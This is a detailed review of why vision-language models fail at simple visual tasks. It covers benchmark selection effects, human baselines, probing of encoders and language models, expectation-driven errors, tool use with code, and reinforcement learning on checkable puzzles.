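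By contrast, HumanSightBench removed questions that models already answered well. It does not specify which models it used for this screening, what score counted as too high, or how many questions it removed. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.6% on the questions that remained. If the screening had removed nine in ten candidates, and GPT-6 Astra could solve all of those, its score on the full set would have been 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 65.6% ≈ 96.6%, close to the single-try scores in Humanity's First Exam. If the screening had removed only a few questions, the full-set score would be near 65.6%. The same uncertainty applies to the counting questions that no model could answer, because the screening would have kept these and removed easier ones.

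Humanity's Sixth Sense describes no step that used models' failures to select tasks, so its 53.6% is the best evidence of the three for a wide gap between models and people. Its writers produced 3,466 tasks, and reviewers kept 522, rejecting most of the others because the answer was plainly visible in the scene or because people might reasonably disagree about it. But this review also removed the simple recognition tasks that models would have found easiest, so the score covers only one demanding kind of visual question.

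A few of its reference answers are also open to dispute. One question asks what caused a heap of items and debris. GPT-6 Astra answered that it was an earthquake, and the grader marked this wrong because the reference answer is that the cause can't be determined from the image. The unjustified guess is a fault, but it doesn't show that the model failed to see something.

The scoring rules also differ, but they make the tests look more alike than they are. The best models do well on Humanity's First Exam even though it has the strictest rule, and no model scores above two thirds on HumanSightBench despite the most lenient rule. GPT-6 Astra's single-try accuracy on HumanSightBench must be between 21.9% (if it never solved a question more than once in three tries) and 65.6% (if it solved each question either every time or never). The large differences in scores must therefore come from the questions.

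For these reasons, none of the figures is an error rate for everyday use, and HumanSightBench warns against taking its scores that way. To estimate such a rate, researchers would have to check the models' answers on a random sample of the images and questions that people actually give them.

A model's score on one skill is also a poor guide to its other skills. The University of Sydney (2026) argues that exams designed for people are misleading when AI takes them. A lawyer who passes the bar exam can usually do related work that the exam does not cover, while a model's pass shows only that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions. A model can also do badly on one visual task and well on another, whereas we might expect a person who could not count the objects in a picture to have trouble with other visual tasks too. GPT-6 Astra solved 27.5% of the counting questions in HumanSightBench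 but 84.0% of the line-tracing questions, although there were only 25 line-tracing questions.

### How well do people do?

Every claim about a gap also depends on a human score, which researchers often measure less carefully than model scores. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers that introduced visual question answering tests. Of these, 52 gave no human score, only one stated a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave the display resolution.

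Kang and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology then measured how much such details matter. They took 960 questions from ten existing tests and reduced each to a choice between two answers. People saw each image either for 80 milliseconds, too short a time to move their eyes, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either before or after seeing the image. The main results come from 100 online participants.

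| | Question after the image | Question before the image |
|---|---|---|
| Image shown for 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Image shown for as long as the person liked | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Viewing conditions alone thus changed human accuracy by 14 points, and by 24 points on one of the ten tests. Knowing the question in advance helped mainly when people had time to search. On a subset of the questions, having to choose from the original list of up to five answers lowered people's accuracy by 16 to 21 points.

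Whether the models beat people depends on how the people were tested. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 scored higher than people who had only a glimpse of the image, but only 6 beat people who read the question first and looked freely. The second comparison is fairer, because most vision-language models also receive the question together with the image. But it is weak evidence about the best current models, since most of the 20 are old or small. The two models from 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, are both among the six. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5%, which is 12.5 points above people in their best condition.

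The same Gemini model scores 41.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, 51.5 points below people. Part of this reversal comes from the format, because a guess between two answers is right half the time, while a guess at a free-form answer is rarely right. HumanVQA's questions also come from published tests, some of which may have been in the models' training data. But no one had selected those questions to be easy for people and hard for models. On this sample, the strongest models share few blind spots. Of the 518 questions that people got right when they read the question first and looked freely, only two were missed by nine or more of the eleven strongest models.

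People can see better than their HumanVQA scores suggest. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, its participants scored only 60.6%, whereas the original V* paper reported 98.95% for people. The images in HumanVQA were at most 6.7 inches wide and nobody could zoom in, so some details may have been too small to make out. HumanSightBench, by contrast, let its reviewers zoom in on the original images but gave three of its eight models resized copies, which may favour people on fine details such as small print.

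Selection also raises human scores, because all three late-2026 tests kept only questions on which people largely agreed. Even so, Faisal reports that the human raters in Humanity's First Exam averaged 90.8% on a single try, below the leading models. A person with a 90.8% chance of being right on each of 16 independent answers would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. People's mistakes probably cluster too, so their real figure would be higher, but the models' 85.8% is no reason to think the models are less reliable than people on this exam.

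The gap in Humanity's Sixth Sense is much harder to attribute to viewing conditions. The best model trails people by 39.5 points, well above the largest effect that Kang and colleagues found for those conditions on any test. People were unsure of their answers to 63 of the 522 tasks but still got 85.7% of those right.

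## Where in the model does visual information get lost?

When a vision-language model miscounts the objects in a picture, you can't tell from its answer which part of the model went wrong. The visual encoder may have discarded the detail needed to count them. If the encoder kept that detail, the language model may have failed to use it, or may have answered based on what such pictures usually show. Some questions about pictures also depend on a fact that isn't in the picture, which the model may not know.

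The cause of an error determines what kind of training would help. If the encoder never captured which way a dog was facing, developers could train it on more images, or on a task that requires detecting direction. If the language model receives that information but doesn't use it, more images for the encoder will change little, and the language model needs training in using its visual tokens. If the model lacks a relevant fact, it needs more text to train on or a way to look the fact up.

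### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to find out what information they contain. To learn whether an encoder registers how many objects an image shows, researchers run the encoder, without changing it, on images whose counts they know, and save the vector x that it produces for each one. They then fit weights w and a constant b for each possible count c, so that the score

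s(c) = w(c) · x + b(c)

is highest for the right count, and test the result on new images. Such a simple classifier can do little computation of its own, so high accuracy means that the vector already held the count in an easily readable form.

In *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), Chandhok, Fan and colleagues applied probes to several older open models, using pictures of one to four objects. In the LLaVA models, a probe on the encoder's output gave the right count for 93% to 94% of images, and a probe on the projector's output did at least as well. The models' written answers were right only 74% to 81% of the time.

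A probe has an advantage over the model because it is trained on the task being tested and chooses from a few fixed answers. Chandhok and colleagues partly addressed this by training the same kind of probe on the language model's output, where it did no better than the model's written answers. But even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

A probe's failure is harder to interpret, because a probe can miss information that the encoder kept. In the same study, probes on the encoder correctly identified whether one object was above, below, left or right of another only about half the time, and the paper attributes this to the encoder losing the information. Yet the larger LLaVA-1.5 model answered these questions in words with 74.0% accuracy, while a language model without the images scored no better than chance. LLaVA-1.5 gets all its information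 about an image from its encoder, so the encoder must have kept more than the probes found. A likely reason is that the probes read the average of all the patch vectors, and averaging removes much of the information about where things are.

### Does the encoder discard the detail?

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (January 2024) makes the best-known case against the encoder. It examined CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, which most open vision-language models then used. CLIP produces a vector for each patch and one summary vector for the whole image. The paper searched two large image collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", meaning images that look clearly different but have nearly the same summary vector. A pair qualified if its cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without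 text.

The researchers then wrote questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The test, MMVP, has 150 image pairs and 300 questions, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it is right about both images. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below the 25% of pairs expected from guessing.

The questions fell into nine types, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. Larger versions of CLIP, trained on more data, made real progress on only two types: colour and an object's state. This suggests that more captioned pictures of the same kind would not have solved the problem.

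But "blind" is too strong, because two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still √(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32 apart, which may be enough for another network to distinguish them. The patch vectors may also hold details that the summary leaves out. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) tested this with photographs in which one object is to the left or right of another. CLIP chose the correct caption 49.0% of the time, which is about chance. LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same encoder with its weights frozen, scored 96.6%.

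The difference came largely from the patch vectors. A retrained LLaVA that received only the summary vector scored 44.2%, against 84.5% for a comparable version with the patch vectors. On MMVP itself, Li and colleagues found that CLIP solved 14.0% of the pairs, while three language models attached to the same encoder solved between 30.7% and 50.0%. The encoder had therefore kept some of the details it seemed to lack. It may still have lost the details needed to solve the pairs that all the models failed.

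*Eyes Wide Shut?* also reported that models built on CLIP did worst on the same types of question as CLIP. This correlation does not prove that the encoder is the cause. *AnchorScore* (2026) examined why categories that are hard for CLIP are also hard for newer models, such as Qwen3.5-27B. Its evidence suggests that the difficulty depends more on how well a category's wording matches the images than on the images alone.

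### Two lines that cross inside one patch

To show that an encoder has lost a detail for good, researchers would need two images that differ in that detail but produce the same visual tokens. For example, both images might show two black lines entering a 14-pixel patch from the left, one near the top and one near the bottom, and two lines leaving on the right at the same heights. In one image the lines cross inside the patch, while in the other they bend towards each other and then apart without touching. Everything outside the patch is identical, and the model is asked where the line that enters near the top leaves the patch.

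If both pictures produce the same tokens, the language model's probability of giving each answer will be the same for both. The correct answers are opposite, so its average accuracy on the two pictures cannot exceed 50%, however well it reasons.

A complete loss like this is probably rare, since a token has room for a lot of detail. More plausibly, the difference is faint, and the model interprets each meeting of the lines correctly with some probability r. Each mistake swaps the two lines, so the model finishes on the right one only if it makes an even number of mistakes. If the lines meet n times and the mistakes are independent, the probability of this is

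P = (1 + (2r − 1)ⁿ) / 2.

With r = 0.95, the model is right 95% of the time when the lines meet once, about 80% when they meet five times and about 67% when they meet ten times. Small losses of visual information in single patches can therefore make a model unreliable on a tangle of lines even if it does well on simple drawings.

The model also has to link each line's starting point to the correct exit, which is an instance of the binding problem. This linking need not happen in the encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) limited how much context CLIP's patch vectors could pick up from one another, and found that the language model could largely make up for the missing context.

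Experiments on such drawings could show where the information is lost. If a probe on the tokens can distinguish a crossing from a near miss but the full model cannot, the language model is failing to use what it receives. If the model answers as though the lines always cross, it may be relying on what drawings usually show. If the probe fails too, researchers could enlarge the crossing fourfold, which spreads it over about 16 patches. If the probe then succeeds, that would suggest the original detail was too fine for the encoder.

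### Does the language model use what it receives?

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared encoders with the full models built on them. In one task, a dot marks a point in a photograph, and the model must choose which of four dots, labelled A to D, marks the same point in a second photograph of the scene, taken in different light or from another angle. To test the encoder alone, the researchers took its vector for the patch under the first dot and chose the option with the most similar vector, which required no training. The full model received the same frozen encoder's output and answered a multiple-choice question.

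| Task (with the DINOv2 encoder) | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the same point in two photographs of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Judge which of two objects is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match parts of similar objects, such as left legs | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same function, such as handles | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
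| Match the style of two artworks | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

On several tasks, the full model did no better with the picture than with a blank image. Fu and colleagues repeated their direct comparison of patch vectors at later stages in four of the tasks, and it generally kept working through the projector and most of the language model's layers, so the information was still there. Tuning the prompt helped only a little. They then trained the encoder, the projector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of weights each time, and found that training the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks.

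The table makes the comparison look more even than it is. For the direct method, the researchers specified which patches to compare and how. The full model has to find the dots, read their labels and work out that it should compare the places they mark. Some of the gap therefore arises because the full model lacks this procedure, which fits the finding that training the language model helped most. The full models in the table also combined these encoders with Vicuna, a language model from 2023, but the drop appeared in three more widely used open models too.

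El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, looked for unused information in somewhat newer models, with up to 8 billion parameters. Most of their probes could read the true count of one to nine objects from the language model's layers, and at earlier layers than those where the model's own answer was easiest to read. When they pushed the model's internal vectors from the count it was about to give towards the true one, accuracy rose, whereas pushes in random directions lowered it.

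This experiment goes further than a probe because it shows that the direction the probe found can change the answer. But the researchers had to know the true count to choose the direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have corrected itself. A more practical test did not need the true count. The researchers used a detector trained on the internal vectors to predict when an answer was wrong, then asked the model again in those cases, which raised accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points.

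Some visual information may go unused because the model's training seldom required it. A probe on LLaVA-NEXT's encoder identified dog breeds with 90.4% accuracy, but the model's written answers were right only 31.0% of the time. Chandhok and colleagues found that 0.17% of the examples in a LLaVA training set concerned dog breeds, and suggest that this was too few for the model to learn to connect the visual features to the breed names. Using a larger language model raised the accuracy of the written answers to 49.4%, still far below the probe's.

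If they are right, models need more examples that pair images with the right answers, not necessarily more images. Depth seems to be a similar case. *DepthLM* reports that leading models, including GPT-5, struggled with three-dimensional structure. But training a vision-language model on images with a few distances given as text made it as accurate as specialised vision models, without changing its architecture.

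### When expectation overrides the picture

Models sometimes report what similar pictures usually show instead of what is in the image, as with the speech bubble that four models misread as a Spanish word. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by altering images of familiar things, such as adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Five leading commercial models of the time identified and counted everything correctly in the original images. They averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones, and 75.7% of their answers matched the usual version. Their accuracy in counting the altered animals' legs was 2.12%.

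A linear probe counted the legs from encoders' features with 95.26% accuracy, which suggests that the features captured the extra leg. This result comes from non-commercial models because outsiders cannot inspect the encoders of commercial ones. Some of the altered images were also hard for people, who scored between about 45% and 96% under time limits.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and easier images. It tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures, such as a normal rabbit and one with four ears. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these figures use the majority answer of 25 people for each picture, which hides individual mistakes.

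On the altered pictures, 77% of the models' wrong answers were the usual count. Each question had four options, so if the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong ones, only a third would have been the usual count. Models missed removals more often than additions, giving the usual count in about two thirds of the cases where a part was missing but in only 22% to 36% of those with extra parts.

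Researchers often call these language-prior errors because they think the expectation comes from text, but the evidence for that is mixed. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name on the altered images, accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points, which suggests that words play a part. But Alzahrani and colleagues replaced words such as "parrot" with "animal" in their questions and found almost no change, so recognising the subject in the picture is enough to trigger the error.

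Models may also learn the expectation from pictures, since photographs constantly show dogs with four legs, so more ordinary photographs could strengthen it. Unusual examples, or training that rewards a model for noticing when a picture breaks the pattern, seem more promising. Models can also pick up an expectation from a single image. Vo and colleagues drew grids in a new pattern with one cell that broke it, and over half of the models' wrong counts for that cell were the number that fit the pattern.

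It is less clear how often the right count is available inside the model. Alzahrani and colleagues increased 14 open models' attention to the parts to be counted. This raised average accuracy by 3.3 points, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each model. A prompt warning that some images might be altered added 4.3 points, and having four of the models reason before answering added 3.8. These gains show that the models did not use some of the evidence available to them, but they are small compared with the 48-point gap between the models and people. Other errors may have a different cause or need a stronger correction.

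### Recognising something without knowing the fact

Other wrong answers have little to do with vision. A model may recognise a moth in a photograph but lack information about where the species lives. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) used a series of questions to separate such errors from failures of recognition. They asked the model whether the picture showed the correct species, person or place, then asked the same about three wrong names. The model passed if it answered yes to the correct name and no to the others. If it passed but got a factual question about the subject wrong, they repeated that question with the name included.

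| Result, as a share of questions | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 6–26% | 9–23% |
| Recognised it, but answered correctly only when given the name | 13–21% | 14–21% |
| Recognised it, but failed even when given the name | 51–64% | 37–38% |

The ranges cover four open models. Missing facts were the most common problem, but they are not perception gaps as defined here, because looking more closely at a moth doesn't reveal where it lives. The exact shares depend on the choice of questions. The researchers removed every question that any of the models could answer when given a blank image, which probably excluded many easy facts.

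The middle row is the most ambiguous. *Too Late to Recall*, by Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, describes such questions as having two steps, recognising the subject and then recalling a fact about it. One explanation is that the model recognises the subject too late in its layers to recall a fact it knows. But the recognition test is also lenient. A model might accept "pale tussock moth" and reject three random insects without being able to name the moth, and giving it the name would then compensate for a failure of vision.

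### Which findings apply to current models?

| Diagnosis | Main evidence | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder confuses different images | *Eyes Wide Shut?* | GPT-4V, Gemini and open models from 2023 |
| The language model leaves visual information unused | Fu and colleagues; El-Shangiti and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, up to 8 billion parameters (2025) |
| Expectation overrides the picture | *Vision Language Models are Biased*; *CounterCount* | GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 (2026) |
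| The model lacks the fact | *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* | Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (2024–2025) |

Researchers have directly repeated only the test for errors of expectation on models from 2026, and those models were not the strongest available. This is partly because that test needs only pictures and answers, while probing or altering a model's internal vectors requires access to its weights. The strongest commercial models may lose information in different places than the small open ones do.

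Researchers can still test commercial models from outside. In the experiment on coloured blocks described earlier, a model did far better once it received its own counts as text. The model had made those counts from the same pictures, so the encoder cannot have been the main obstacle for those questions.

Cropping an image, which helped the coding agents on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, is harder to interpret. It can give the encoder a sharper view of a small detail, but it also removes the surroundings that prompt the usual answer. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their altered images, accuracy rose from 17% to 38%.

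## How much of the gap has closed without new kinds of sensor data?

Scores on BabyVision, a test of early visual skills, rose sharply within months of the test's release in January 2026. For one of the models that improved most, NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8 27B* lists only text, images and video as training data. It gives no amounts, so the improvement may have involved many more images, but apparently no new kind of data. If AI models had failed at simple visual tasks because they lacked touch, movement or some other kind of experience, their scores should have stayed low until developers supplied it.

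### A test made from children's puzzles

Chen and colleagues based BabyVision's 22 task types on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They collected about 4,000 images from the internet and ended up with 388 questions whose answers two experts independently agreed on. About a third are multiple choice, and the rest ask for a short answer such as a number. Sixteen adults with university degrees took the whole test and averaged 94.1%.

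The best model in January, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7% over three runs, and GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4%. Both used their highest reasoning setting. Gemini scored 83.3% on one kind of line-following task that most other models failed almost completely, but only 20.5% on counting the blocks in a three-dimensional stack, where adults scored 100%. Making models larger helped only modestly. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 14.6% with 4 billion parameters, 13.1% with 8 billion and 22.2% with 235 billion.

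Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, 20 per age group, all from one school. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 percentage points. That is a difference of only about four questions, so the comparison with children is rough.

### How the scores rose

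Later scores come mainly from the companies that make the models. These companies often report one score for the model alone and another for the model when it can write and run Python code. The main sources are Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* (February), Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (July 2026), and the Qwen3.8-27B model card (August) from Qwen, Alibaba's model team.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Without code | With code | Source |
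|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | – | Chen and colleagues |
| February | Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 43.3% | 52.3% | Alibaba Cloud |
| July | Kimi K3 | – | 85.7% | Moonshot AI |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 88.9% | Moonshot AI |
| July | Claude Fable 5 | – | 90.5% | Moonshot AI |
| August | Qwen3.6-27B (released in April) | 28.9% | – | Qwen |
| August | Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% | Qwen |
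| August | Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% | Qwen |

In January, the best model scored 44.4 points below adults. The best unaided score in the table closes 36% of that gap, and the best score with code closes 92%. In June, the online tracker LLM Stats (2026) listed the open model Kimi K2.6 at 68.5%, though the model may have used code.

Access to Python helps some models more than others. Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-27B score about the same without code, but code adds 5.7 points for the first and 19.9 for the second. To benefit, a model has to work out what to measure and write a program that measures it, and the newer model seems much better at this.

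### Sharper images, crops and measurements

The simplest way to improve a model's vision is to give it more pixels. If a square picture is shrunk from 1,344 pixels wide to 448, two lines that were 6 pixels apart end up only 2 pixels apart. Keeping the full size preserves the distance, but with 14-pixel patches the picture needs 96 × 96 = 9,216 patches instead of 32 × 32 = 1,024. The companies' score tables do not show how much of the rise in scores came from higher resolution.

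Cropping gives some of the same benefit with fewer patches. A model can cut out a region a third as wide and a third as high as the full image and encode it as a separate 448-pixel image. This keeps the region at full sharpness and adds only 1,024 patches. The model has to learn where to crop, which developers can teach through reinforcement learning, by rewarding successful attempts, as they did with the open models DeepEyes and PixelReasoner. On V*, the test of finding small details in large images, Qwen3.5 scored 91.1% alone and 95.8% with code, so code eliminated about half of its errors.

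Writing code to measure an image is a bigger change. A program can read every pixel and return an exact count, length or position as text, so the measurement does not depend on what the visual encoder kept. Code also helps on ZeroBench, a very hard visual test. When Moonshot AI gave models five tries at each question, Claude Fable 5 solved 23% without Python and 46% with it, and Kimi K3 went from 23% to 41%.

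### Following a line with a program

One BabyVision question shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, each joined by a winding line to a coloured bin. The cup's line leads to the blue bin, the newspaper's to the yellow one and the apple core's to the green one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got the newspaper right but swapped the other two. In its reasoning, it described the cup's line as curving down, running around the outside of the maze and going up to the green bin. Chen and colleagues attribute the error to the model switching lines where they cross.

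A program could solve a clean drawing of this kind in four steps:

1. Mark every pixel that belongs to a line, and thin each line until it is one pixel wide.
2. Start at the cup and move from each marked pixel to the next, recording the position.
3. At a crossing, take the exit that requires the smallest turn. If the line arrives at an angle of 30° and the exits lie at 35°, 120° and 300°, the turns are 5°, 90° and 90°, so the program takes the first exit.
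4. Stop at a bin and report its colour.

The program always records its exact position, which a description such as "curves down" does not provide. A model's occasional mistakes at crossings add up, as calculated earlier, but a program that handles clean crossings without error stays just as accurate on longer lines.

The model still has to recognise the cup and the bins, decide which pixels belong to lines, and check that the result makes sense. The rule for crossings can also fail when two lines touch and then bend sharply apart, because the program may follow the wrong one. In a photograph of tangled cables, shadows and hidden sections could make the first step fail. The method therefore works best on drawings, which are common in BabyVision but rare in everyday vision.

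Drawing the answer helps less than computing it. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the questions so that image generators could answer by marking the picture, for example by drawing a path through a maze. The best of the three generators got 18.3% right, and none solved any of the mazes or line-connecting puzzles.

### Training on answers that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning can also improve the model's unaided answers. In a common method called GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and training makes the better answers more likely. Each answer receives an advantage

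A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of ten answers are right, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each right answer receives +2 and each wrong one −0.5. If all ten are wrong, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing from that question.

Chen and colleagues used this method to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on 1,400 new puzzles of the same kinds as BabyVision's. The model's BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%.

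| Family of tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fine discrimination | 12.7% | 19.4% |
| Spatial perception | 15.0% | 20.9% |
| Pattern recognition | 15.0% | 20.9% |
| Visual tracking | 10.8% | 9.6% |

Tracking was the only family that did not improve. Its accuracy fell by 1.2 points, which is only about one question, since the published percentages imply that the family has about 83 questions. Within the family, accuracy fell from 12.3% to 3.5% on connecting lines and from 20.0% to 15.0% on mazes, stayed at zero on one kind of line-following task, and rose from 5.6% to 13.9% on reading metro maps. In other families, accuracy did not change on counting clusters and fell on paper folding and rotation patterns.

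Chen and colleagues suggest that this training mainly encourages longer reasoning in words, which doesn't help much with following a curve. But the method also has little to reinforce when the model almost never succeeds. That may be why accuracy on finding the odd one out, which doesn't involve following a curve, rose only from zero to 2.1%.

Later models using code must have improved at tracking. Claude Fable 5's score of 90.5% is about 351 correct answers, and only about 305 questions are outside the tracking family, so it must have solved at least 46 of the 83 tracking questions. That is about 55%, compared with 43.4% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in January. The unaided scores in the table are too low to support the same inference.

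Another weakness of GRPO is that every word of an answer receives the same advantage. A model that misreads part of a picture but happens to reach the right answer is rewarded for the misreading too. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, address this with a second model, Perceval, which compares an answer with the picture and lists the exact phrases that misdescribe it. The words in those phrases then receive

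A′ = A − α|A|,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the penalty. With α = 0.5, a misreading in a right answer with an advantage of +2 receives only +1. In a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.5, it receives −0.75.

The smaller of the two models Min and colleagues trained, with 3 billion parameters, gained about 4% more than with ordinary GRPO on finding objects in large images, 3% more on mathematics and charts, and 1% more on tests that demand careful perception. It improved on mathematics and charts even though they applied the penalty only to perception tasks. But the method helped least on the careful-perception tests, which are the closest to the perception gap. Perceval is also a small vision-language model, so it may miss some of the same details as the model it corrects.

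It is hard to tell how much such training contributed to the companies' results. Alibaba Cloud credits Qwen3.5's improvements after initial training mainly to reinforcement learning on many more tasks, with an emphasis on difficulty and variety. But Qwen3.5 also learned from far more images paired with text than its predecessor did, and outsiders cannot separate the two effects.

### Practice on a familiar kind of puzzle

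BabyVision's questions and answers have been public since January, so they may have entered some models' training data. Developers could also have trained their models on similar puzzles, as Chen and colleagues did. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because a model that had memorised them would gain little from using code, and using code raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by almost 20 points.

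Practice on similar puzzles is harder to rule out as an explanation. If the models' general visual skill had improved, they should also have improved on other images. Roboflow's *Qwen3.6 27B vs Qwen3.8 27B* (2026) compares two models of the same size on real-world images, and Qwen reports further tests of both. The last column below counts everything short of 100% as error.

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Change in errors |
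|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision, without code | 28.9% | 65.7% | −52% |
| MathVision (competition problems with figures) | 85.1% | 90.0% | −33% |
| CharXiv (scientific charts) | 78.4% | 83.7% | −25% |
| RealWorldQA (photographs from vehicles and other settings) | 84.1% | 85.9% | −11% |
| Roboflow, reasoning | 59.2% | 62.0% | −7% |
| Roboflow, counting | 67.1% | 64.9% | +7% |

Errors fell most on puzzles, problems and charts, and least on photographs of ordinary scenes. Practice on puzzles with checkable answers would produce this pattern, even if the developers never used BabyVision itself. Roboflow's *Qwen3.5-27B vs Qwen3.8 27B* (2026) gives 67.6% for the oldest model, so counting accuracy on Roboflow's images has not improved over three generations. However, a change of two or three points may be due to chance, and Qwen3.8-27B took less than half as long per image as Qwen3.6-27B, so it may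 have reasoned less.

The contrast is even larger for Kimi K3, which scored 85.7% on BabyVision with Python but only 46.0% for counting in Roboflow's *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3* (2026), where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.6%. On PerceptionBench, Moonshot AI's private test of basic visual skills, Kimi K3, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 57% and 60%, compared with 86% to 91% on BabyVision with Python. PerceptionBench may contain harder questions, and its scores appear to be for models without tools, so the difference between the two sets of scores doesn't measure how much the models had practised.

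Researchers could get a clearer answer by following BabyVision's procedure to write new questions after a model's release, checking the questions on people, and testing the model with and without code. If the model did as well on the new questions as on the old ones, memorisation could not explain its score. Practice on the same types of puzzle still could explain it, so the test would also need types of task that BabyVision does not include.

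### Whether tools count as seeing

A perception-rooted gap, as defined here, is a failure to extract or use what is visible, so a system that extracts it with a program has closed the gap for that task, even if the model's own vision is no better than before. People also use aids. They trace a maze with a pencil, mark objects as they count them, and measure a parking space when they are unsure about it. Someone who wants to know how many screws are in a photograph needs the right number, and it matters little whether a neural network or a program counted them.

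That reply is weaker when time is short. In the experiment at the California Institute of Technology, people who knew the question in advance were right 68.7% of the time after seeing an image for 80 milliseconds. Qwen3.8-27B took an average of 18 seconds per image in Roboflow's test, long enough for a car at 50 kilometres an hour to travel 250 metres. The delay is shrinking quickly, from 80.4 seconds with Qwen3.5-27B to 42.1 with Qwen3.6-27B and 18 with Qwen3.8-27B.

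Cost is a smaller obstacle for single pictures. Roboflow's average cost for Qwen3.8-27B is $0.0009 per image, about a fifth of the cost for Qwen3.5-27B. But the highest BabyVision scores come from larger models running at maximum effort. Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, so 20,000 tokens of reasoning about one picture would cost $0.30, over 300 times the Qwen3.8-27B average.

These costs multiply with video. Qwen3.8-27B samples two frames a second by default, or 7,200 an hour. Examining each frame as a separate image would cost about $6.50 at Roboflow's average and $2,160 at 30 cents a frame. Code can be much cheaper than reasoning if one program works for every frame, as it might for a fixed camera above a conveyor belt. When a camera moves through a crowded street, the background, the lighting and the visible parts of each object change constantly, so a simple program is more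 likely to fail. BabyVision contains only still images, so a high score on it is no evidence that a model can handle such a scene.

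## Does adding images, video and sound make a model know more about the world?

A model can get better at reading pictures, as the rise in BabyVision scores shows, without learning anything new about the world. To test whether sensor data also adds knowledge, researchers would ideally train two models on the same text, add images, video or sound to the training of only one, and then question both in writing. Most large models have no such counterpart, so many studies compare models that are only roughly matched.

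### The same text, with and without video

Tong and colleagues came closest to the ideal. They trained one network on 520 billion tokens of text, and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of video, captioned images, or a mixture that also included video labelled with actions. Apart from the ready-made image encoder, each network started from random weights.

Training minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

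L = L_text + 3 × L_vision

L_text is the usual penalty for a language model, −log p for each token, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. For L_vision, the encoder turns a frame into vectors z, and the researchers mix these with random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t)ε + tz, with t drawn at random between 0 and 1.

The network receives z_t along with the earlier text and frames, and must predict z − ε, the direction from the noise to the frame. L_vision is the squared error of this prediction. After training, the network can turn pure noise into a new frame in 25 steps.

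The researchers measured text performance by perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 13 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. The network that also trained on video did slightly better than the text-only one on unseen web text and slightly worse on a collection of notes that was less like its training data. Captioned images hurt text performance the most, which Tong and colleagues attribute to the captions being worded differently from ordinary web text.

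These effects are tiny, and visual data sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. In a later experiment, it improved perplexity on web text from 13.6 to 13.3 for ordinary networks, but worsened it from 12.0 to 12.3 for mixture-of-experts networks, which send each token through only a few of many small subnetworks.

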